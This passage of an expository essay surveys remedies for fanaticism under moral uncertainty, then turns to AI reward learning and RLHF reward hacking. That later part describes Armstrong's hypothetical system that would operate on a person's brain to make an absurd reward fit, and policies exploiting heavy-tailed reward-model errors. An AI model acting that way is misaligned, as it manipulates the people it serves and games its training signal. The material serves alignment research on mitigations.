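The choice of $k$ can therefore decide the outcome. In the welfare example, trimming 1% removes the hypothesis that simple systems count, and the project for insects wins because of a hypothesis with 4.9% credence. Trimming 10% removes that hypothesis too, and the project for people wins. The result can also depend on how the agent divides its theories. With $k$ at 10%, a theory with 15% credence stays in the sum, but if the agent splits it into two nearly identical versions with 7.5% each, the rule drops one of them.

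The median rule gives up much more, because it ignores every other theory once one theory has over half of the credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Under the median rule, this person should eat meat. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

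Neither rule avoids Gustafsson's problem. In the example with the bold and safe options, the favored theory ends up with 60% of the credence, so an agent using the median rule takes the bold option every time. For the trimmed mean, suppose the argument leaves the other theory with only 8% and the bold option is worth −100 under it instead of 1. Trimming 10% discards the −100, so the agent takes the bold option. Before reading the argument, it could have calculated that this plan is worth $0.92 \times 5 - 0.08 \times 100 = -3.4$ under either theory, compared with 4 for the safe plan.

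### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct remedy is to treat every sufficiently small probability as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects some proposed thresholds. In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. More recently, Bradley Monton proposed one in two quadrillion. An agent using Buffon's threshold would ignore Baker's fanatical theory, which has a credence of one in 100,000, but an agent using Condorcet's would not. None of the three thresholds helps in the welfare example, where the widest definition of who counts has a credence of one in a thousand.

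The effect of a threshold also depends on how finely the agent describes the possibilities. If it divides its credence among enough amplifications of each theory, every one of them falls below the threshold. Kosonen mentions a possible repair, which is to group possibilities that have the same utility.

Some versions of the rule also violate dominance, because they treat a ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than no ticket. Using small probabilities to break ties fixes this case, but Kosonen shows that violations remain in more complicated ones. Baker reports a related objection from Yoaav Isaacs: if a lottery almost certainly pays a penny and otherwise brings doom, the rule treats it as a sure penny.

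Small probabilities can also add up. Suppose an agent ignores credences below 1% and gives 1,000 rival theories a credence of 0.1% each. It receives 1,000 offers, each with a small benefit, but according to one theory, a different one each time, accepting is an atrocity. The agent ignores that theory and accepts. By the end, it is certain to have committed an atrocity, whichever theory is true. It would have refused the same offers as a single package. Its preferences are therefore circular, since it prefers accepting each further offer to stopping, but prefers accepting none to accepting all of them. Baker cites a more general dilemma from Pietro Cibinel, in which discounting small probabilities either fails to prevent fanaticism or leads to cycles.

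Kosonen discusses a version called tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, much as the trimmed mean does with theories. Tail discounting avoids the dominance violations but is open to money pumps. Combining gambles can push the probability of an outcome below the threshold, so the agent may value a combination differently from its parts.

The related proposal to ignore whatever one knows to be false has the same weakness. Kosonen's example uses two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays a fortune if all seven numbers are right, and ticket B pays a modest prize if at least five are. Suppose the agent owns B and knows that A will lose, but doesn't know whether B will. If it learns that five of its numbers are right, someone will offer to swap B for A. It will then no longer know that A loses, so it will accept. The agent now sees that future swap as a mistake,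 so it pays a fee to prevent the offer, even though it could have kept B for free.

An agent that is uncertain about its goal could easily be in this position. If it ignores a high-stakes theory now but might later find evidence for it, it has a reason to give up resources to stop its future self from acting on that evidence.

### Bargaining between theories

Instead of averaging scores, an agent can imagine that its theories negotiate. In the moral parliament, a proposal by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and they debate and bargain over what to do. This leaves open what the delegates would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise with a standard model from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. The agent chooses the option that maximizes

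$$\prod_i \big(v_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i},$$

where $v_i(a)$ is the option's expected value under theory $i$, and $d_i$ is the value under that theory of the disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails.

Except for the disagreement point, this is the product rule from the earlier discussion of dividing effort. That rule amounts to logarithmic outer curvature, so the model needs no shared scale. If value is linear and no project gets anything without an agreement, the model again divides a budget between rival projects in proportion to credence. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find this way of dividing donations intuitively attractive and report that some philanthropists already do something like it.

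There is no actual negotiation, so no fact determines what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points:

- Each theory gets the worst result that any available option has under it.
- A theory chosen at random, with a probability equal to its credence, dictates the choice.
- The agent does nothing, or does whatever is best for non-moral reasons.

The choice between them can matter more than the credences. In the budget example, let $d_i$ be the share that project $i$ would receive without an agreement. Its final share is then

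$$b_i = d_i + p_i\Big(1 - \sum_j d_j\Big).$$

If a theory has 1% credence but its project would receive 30% of the budget without an agreement, it ends up with 30.7%. If two projects would each receive half the budget without an agreement, nothing remains to bargain over, and the project of the theory with 1% credence keeps its half.

The third disagreement point also allows a new kind of swamping. An agreement must be at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory. Suppose the agent gives a credence of one in a billion to a theory on which any action is worse than doing nothing. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, this theory alone prevents the agent from ever acting. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version in which each theory's representative receives resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. A natural default would then be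 for each representative to spend its own share, which leaves the representatives of improbable theories with little to bargain with.

Setting the disagreement point at the worst available results brings back the problem with irrelevant options. In the grant-making example, again with equal credences, bargaining from that point favors eradicating the disease, but it favors cash once the rat experiment is added as an option. Excluding options that are worse on every theory fixes this, as it does with variance.

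Bargaining also works badly when the agent considers its decisions separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the spending decision matters more, and a common-sense theory, under which the decision about killing matters more. If she considers the decisions together, she can compromise by letting two die and spending the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories. No such trade is possible when she considers each decision separately, so she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 on both theories.

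The model is therefore sensitive to which issues matter most within a theory, but not to whether one theory has more at stake than another. It also fails in Gustafsson's example, where the agent takes the bold option with 60% probability after the argument arrives. This plan is worth 3.64 under either theory, while the safe plan is worth 4.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are also uneasy about the risk aversion that produces proportional splits. If value is linear, splitting a budget evenly has the same expected value under each theory as tossing a coin to decide which project gets everything, so their model ranks the two equally. People who like to split their donations probably like the coin toss less. In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging with rescaled theories. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic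 Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the comparison an open question.

### Using the agent's own desires

Makins keeps the averaging and changes the numbers that go into it. For each theory, the agent asks how much it would want an option if that theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns. If $d(a \mid T_i)$ is the strength of that desire, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i \, d(a \mid T_i).$$

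The lottery winner described earlier thought the family-centred view more likely but had to give the money to a malaria charity, because the impartial view scored the charity at 1,000. Suppose instead that the choice depends on the strength of the winner's desires. If they were certain of the impartial view, their desire to help the charity would be only 50, and their desire to help the family 30. If they were certain of the family-centred view, their desires would match its scores of 40 for the charity and 60 for the family. The probability-weighted averages are then 44 for the charity and 48 for the family, so the family gets the money.

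All the numbers now measure the strength of the agent's desires, so the theories don't need to share a scale. The agent can even include theories that assign no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, by asking how strongly it would want to obey them if they were correct. Higher stakes can still strengthen a desire, but not necessarily in proportion.

Makins accepts that swamping can return for an agent with extreme enough desires, but thinks it is less objectionable then because the agent cares that much. A strong form of motivational internalism holds that anyone who judges an act to be right must have an overriding desire to do it. Makins concedes that this would make swamping unavoidable, but suggests that people who hold this view have little reason to object to swamping.

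The proposal explains how a real person can be rational without being fanatical. It is less useful to someone who wants to do whatever is right and is asking how much a high-stakes theory should influence their choices. If their desires match the theory's values exactly, they are back to plain averaging. If their desires don't match, they have in effect chosen an outer curve. Makins is concerned only with instrumental rationality, which doesn't determine which curve to choose.

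### The remedies compared

The last column of the table concerns whether an agent later carries out the plan it would have chosen at the start.

| Remedy | Prevents swamping? | Sensitive to differences in stakes between theories? | Consistent over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | Yes | Yes, if expectations are finite |
| Bounded outer curvature | Yes, if the agent is certain of the ceiling | Only well below the ceiling | Yes |
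| Equal variance within each decision | Yes | No | No |
| Equal variance across all possible decisions | Yes, except in rare decisions | No, only to differences between decisions | Yes, if the scales stay fixed |
| Trimmed mean | Only by theories within the trimmed credence | Partly | No |
| Highest median | Yes | Not once a theory has over half the credence | No |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Only below the threshold | Yes, above the threshold | No |
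| Nash bargaining | Depends on the disagreement point | No, only to differences within a theory | No |
| The agent's own desires | Depends on the desires | As far as the desires are | Yes, if the desires stay fixed |

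## What happens when an AI system optimizes an uncertain or mistaken goal?

Some AI systems infer their goals from what people do, and may be able to change that evidence. Armstrong's *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* (2017) describes a system that learns what a person wants by watching them, but can also operate on the person's brain to change their behavior.

Armstrong splits every explanation of behavior into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Suppose the system performs surgery on a person, who then acts exactly like someone pursuing a new reward. The sensible explanation is that the surgery overrode what they wanted, but their behavior also fits the explanation that they were always rational and wanted the new reward if the surgery took place. No behavior can rule this out, so a Bayesian system assigns some small credence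 $\varepsilon$ to explanations on which the new reward is the right one.

If the system doesn't operate, all the explanations agree on the reward, and the system can achieve some ordinary value $V$. If it does operate, it can pick whichever new reward has the highest attainable value, $\Omega$, and make the person fit it. Ignoring anything the ordinary reward would still yield after the surgery, the system operates if

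$$\varepsilon\,\Omega > V.$$

If $V$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, it operates when $\Omega$ is above 100 million. The new reward can be absurd. One example from the comments is a reward for the human not eating, which is easy to maximize in a suitably modified human.

The credence the system needs before it operates depends on which rewards the designers allow. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the ordinary reward reaches 0.5, the credence must be above one half. If the designers also allow every amplification of every reward, $\Omega$ has no limit and any positive credence is enough.

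Armstrong suggested dividing each reward by the highest value the system could achieve under it, but wasn't sure this would always work if the system did it only once, at the start. Suppose the system can initially achieve at most 100 under each of two rewards, so it divides both by 100. It then discovers how to achieve a million under the second. That is worth 10,000 on the scale set at the start, so a credence of one in 10,000 in the second reward is enough to override the first. The system could rescale again, but then its later choices would conflict with its earlier plans, as they do when it normalizes variance within each decision.

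### Errors in a fixed reward

A system with a single goal has a related problem if the goal contains errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgments of responses, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The score $U$ is the true utility $V$ plus an error $X$. To keep the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a base model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of responses $P$ and the base distribution $Q$:

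$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. For a power law, the argument takes a few lines. Suppose the base model produces a score above $M$ with probability $M^{-\alpha}$. A new policy copies the base model almost always, but with probability $1/\sqrt{M}$ it produces one of these extreme responses. This adds at least about $M \times 1/\sqrt{M} = \sqrt{M}$ to the average score. The penalty is approximately

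$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \ln \frac{M^{-1/2}}{M^{-\alpha}} = \frac{(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}) \ln M}{\sqrt{M}},$$

which goes to zero as $M$ grows. The table compares this with an exponential tail, where the base probability is $e^{-M}$.

| Extreme score $M$ | How often the policy produces it | Added score | KL, power law with index 2 | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
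| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.13 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |

Under the exponential tail, the divergence grows as fast as the score. Under the power law, the policy gets more score for less divergence.

A probability of $1/\sqrt{M}$ doesn't work for every heavy tail. For example, if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $e^{-x^{0.8}}$, the divergence grows roughly as $M^{0.3}$. The general proof instead uses $c/M$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average score, for any $c$, while the divergence still vanishes.

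If true utility is light-tailed, a policy that diverges only slightly from the base model can't have much more true utility than the base model, so nearly all of the added score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A rare response with an enormous error has the same effect on the average as an improbable goal hypothesis with enormous stakes.

If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility instead grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. For example, if utility and error are both standard normal and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 10.

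Even light-tailed error can limit how much selecting for a high score raises utility, if the error isn't independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is standard normal and the score equals utility, except when utility is between −1 and 1, where the score has added normal error with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But the highest scores come almost entirely from responses with utility between −1 and 1, because only those have noisy scores, so selecting for a high score can't raise utility much above 1.

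### When utility and error both have heavy tails

If utility is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence no longer limits how much utility a policy can gain. The policy can then gain a huge amount of utility, a huge amount of error, or both, and the KL penalty does not determine which.

More assumptions give a more definite answer. Suppose utility and error are independent power laws and we keep only the responses that score above some high threshold $t$. By the principle of a single big jump, either utility or error alone usually explains such a score. If the tail index is $a$ for utility and a smaller $b$ for error, utility is the explanation with a probability of about $t^{\,b-a}$. It is then worth at least $t$, so average utility grows roughly as

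$$t^{\,1-(a-b)}.$$

Selecting for high scores can still raise utility when error has the heavier tail. With a tail index of 2 for error and 2.5 for utility, only about one in a thousand of the scores above a million is due to high utility, but average utility among those scores still rises to about 1,700. With a utility index of 3.5, selection adds almost no utility. Kwa and colleagues proved that the gain disappears in the limit when the utility index exceeds the error index by more than 1.

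Much less is known about errors that depend on utility, as real errors probably do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They proved that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence, but their summary gives no results for cases where the goal is heavy-tailed.

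Their first result is reassuring. Let the goal and the error be jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, where $a > b$. Among outcomes that score above a high level $m$, the average value of the goal is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With variances of 4 and 1, this is $0.8m$ if the two are independent, $0.71m$ if their covariance is 1, and $m$ if it is −1. Optimization keeps working, even though the correlation between score and goal goes to zero among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

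In the second example, the goal's value has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error has a power-law distribution with a minimum of 1. Large errors are more likely when the goal's value is low. Among scores above $m$, the goal's average value is about $m^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the error's tail index, so optimizing for higher scores drives that average toward zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Among scores above 100, the average is about 0.01 if the index is 1 and one millionth if the index is 3.

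But a score of 100 is also much rarer with the lighter tail. If we instead compare equally selective choices, such as the top one in a million outcomes by score, the goal's average value is about one millionth under either tail index. The harm in this example comes from the link between large errors and low values of the goal. The tail index only determines how high the scores are when that harm occurs.

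### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

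Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of producing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore seem safe from catastrophic Goodhart, although a better search might find larger errors.

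Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that too much optimization against small reward models lowers true performance, which light tails don't fully explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are dependent in practice.

Newer measurements support this. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studied a method in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The study used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and six recent reward models. Correct answers usually scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance.

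Even with normal distributions, that is enough for optimization to backfire. If correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and incorrect ones have a lower mean $\mu_w$ and a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly $N^*$ answers, where

$$\ln N^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

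Drawing more than $N^*$ answers tends to make the chosen one worse. If the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c$ is 1, $N^*$ is about 270,000 when $\sigma_w$ is 1.2, about 260 when it is 1.3 and only 7 when it is 1.5. Heavy-tailed scores do no harm if correct answers have the heavier tail. Yano and colleagues also proposed a rule that estimates $N^*$ from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With the reward model that failed most often, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where sampling more answers had made results worse.

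A single measurement for a whole reward model can also hide differences between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found wide variation. Their scores have a maximum, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to it. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, always picking the highest-scoring answer typically reduced accuracy once $N$ was large enough. A more cautious rule, which picks answers with probability proportional to their score, avoided this decline but stopped improving early. A rule that adjusted its caution to each prompt's tail reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule, also without the decline.

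### A penalty that works for heavier tails

One remedy is to replace KL divergence with a penalty that reacts more strongly to rare, extreme changes. The Rényi divergence of order $\rho > 1$ is

$$D_\rho(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\rho-1} \ln \sum_x P(x)^\rho\, Q(x)^{1-\rho}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\rho$ approaches KL divergence as $\rho$ goes to 1. The earlier policy that produced scores of a million 0.1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.02 under a power law with index 2, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8.

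Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average score, provided that the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. Power laws are heavier than that, but a similar calculation covers them. With a fixed Rényi budget, a policy can give scores above $M$ a probability of about $M^{-\alpha(\rho-1)/\rho}$, so the added score is about

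$$M^{\,1-\alpha(\rho-1)/\rho}.$$

This stays bounded if the tail index $\alpha$ is above $\rho/(\rho-1)$, which is 2 for order $\rho = 2$ and about 1.11 for order $\rho = 10$, so the designers still need some idea of how heavy the tail is.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a smaller reward model and judging the results with a stronger one. Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers made the tail heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but has the opposite effect to concave outer curvature, which compresses high scores. With the KL penalty, the training score kept rising while the judge's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the judge's score mostly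 rose and then levelled off.

They found a similar pattern without altering the scores when they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. The attack produced a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Both experiments used a reward model as the judge, so the results show better agreement between two imperfect measures, which is weaker evidence than a gain in true utility.

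### Bounding the reward

Developers can also bend the reward itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to do this. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 prompts, with a reward model that picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference response and applies the sigmoid function,

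$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1, then averages the result over ten reference responses. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rate is against the model before this training, with another language model as judge and a correction for length. That starting model scores 4.56 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

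| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the model exploits the reward. The log-sigmoid is concave everywhere and has a ceiling but no floor. The sigmoid has both, so it has to be convex for low scores. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the floor, because they also use different reference points.

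The sigmoid may help mainly by stabilizing training, rather than by limiting large errors. Fu and colleagues argue that huge rewards destabilize the part of the training algorithm that predicts future rewards, and the sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that has no such part. It had only a limited effect on the best model produced during training. Its main benefit was keeping performance high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before it falls. One of the four base models they tested, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse even with the original score.

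Bounding the reward makes the KL penalty effective again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. With a KL divergence of 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1, however heavy the tail was before the reward was bounded.

This works only if developers apply a curved utility function to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that instead maximizes a bounded function of the average score, minus a KL penalty. The scores being averaged are still heavy-tailed, so the system can bring the bounded function close to its upper bound with almost no KL divergence while gaining almost no true utility.

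Bounding a reward with an increasing function preserves its ranking of responses, so it can't correct a reward that ranks them wrongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward too far must reduce true performance, and proposes tuning how strongly to optimize.

Bounding an agent's reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true goal is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. Designers therefore need to know whether an extreme score is more likely to be an error or a real difference in value. Someone assessing a moral theory with enormous stakes must decide the same thing.

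### Is Bayesian uncertainty enough?

In principle, a system could avoid these problems by reasoning about the errors in its reward. Suppose each outcome's score is its true utility plus an error, and the two are independent standard normals. The expected utility of an outcome with score $u$ is then $u/2$, so a Bayesian system halves each score, and the utility it gets matches its estimate on average. If its beliefs are correct, maximizing expected utility is the best it can do.

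Small mistakes in those beliefs can matter a great deal. Suppose the error actually has a Student distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution except in the tails. At a score of 2, the true expected utility is about 0.9, close to the system's estimate of 1. At a score of 20, the system expects 10, but the true figure is about 0.55. A system with the right beliefs would prefer a score of around 5. The mistaken system optimizes toward higher scores, where it has the least data and its estimates depend most on its prior.

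The AI researcher Abram Demski argues more generally in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that if each candidate goal is somewhat wrong, a weighted average of them is also somewhat wrong. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimization.

Demski accepts that a system can avoid systematic disappointment if it is calibrated, meaning that nobody could predictably improve its estimates by shifting them up or down. But Bayesian updating guarantees calibration only if one of the system's hypotheses is true, and the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses a system inside it can represent. People also may not have an exact utility function for any hypothesis to match. Even a calibrated system has little experience of extreme values, so its estimates of them may still be wrong.

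A broad prior over goals reduces the risk that an AI system gives too little credence to the right one. The system may still sacrifice the right goal to satisfy many wrong ones.

A commenter on Demski's post points out that this worry assumes the right goal is roughly linear in resources. If value drops steeply when some key ingredient is missing, and the system knows this, it will avoid removing that ingredient. The commenter also proposes defining the right goal as the output of a specified process for constructing preferences, which puts it among the hypotheses by definition. Demski agreed that more assumptions are needed but hesitated to make them about resources. Demski suggested instead that hypotheses with substantial credence should agree about a lot, because they are all attempts to explain the same data. This makes it harder to satisfy most of them while badly failing one.

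That suggestion is plausible for familiar situations, where the data constrain every hypothesis. It helps less in the extreme situations that strong optimization leads to, and it doesn't help with amplifications, which by construction fit the data equally well.

Demski is inclined to limit optimization as well. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top 1% of the actions that a trusted base policy might take, instead of picking the best action it can find. No action is more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy, which limits the Rényi divergence of infinite order. If the average size of the error was finite under the base policy, it can grow by a factor of at most 100, even if the error is heavy-tailed. The same limit applies to good outcomes. If the base policy would find a brilliant solution once in a trillion attempts, the quantilizer will find it at most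 once in ten billion.
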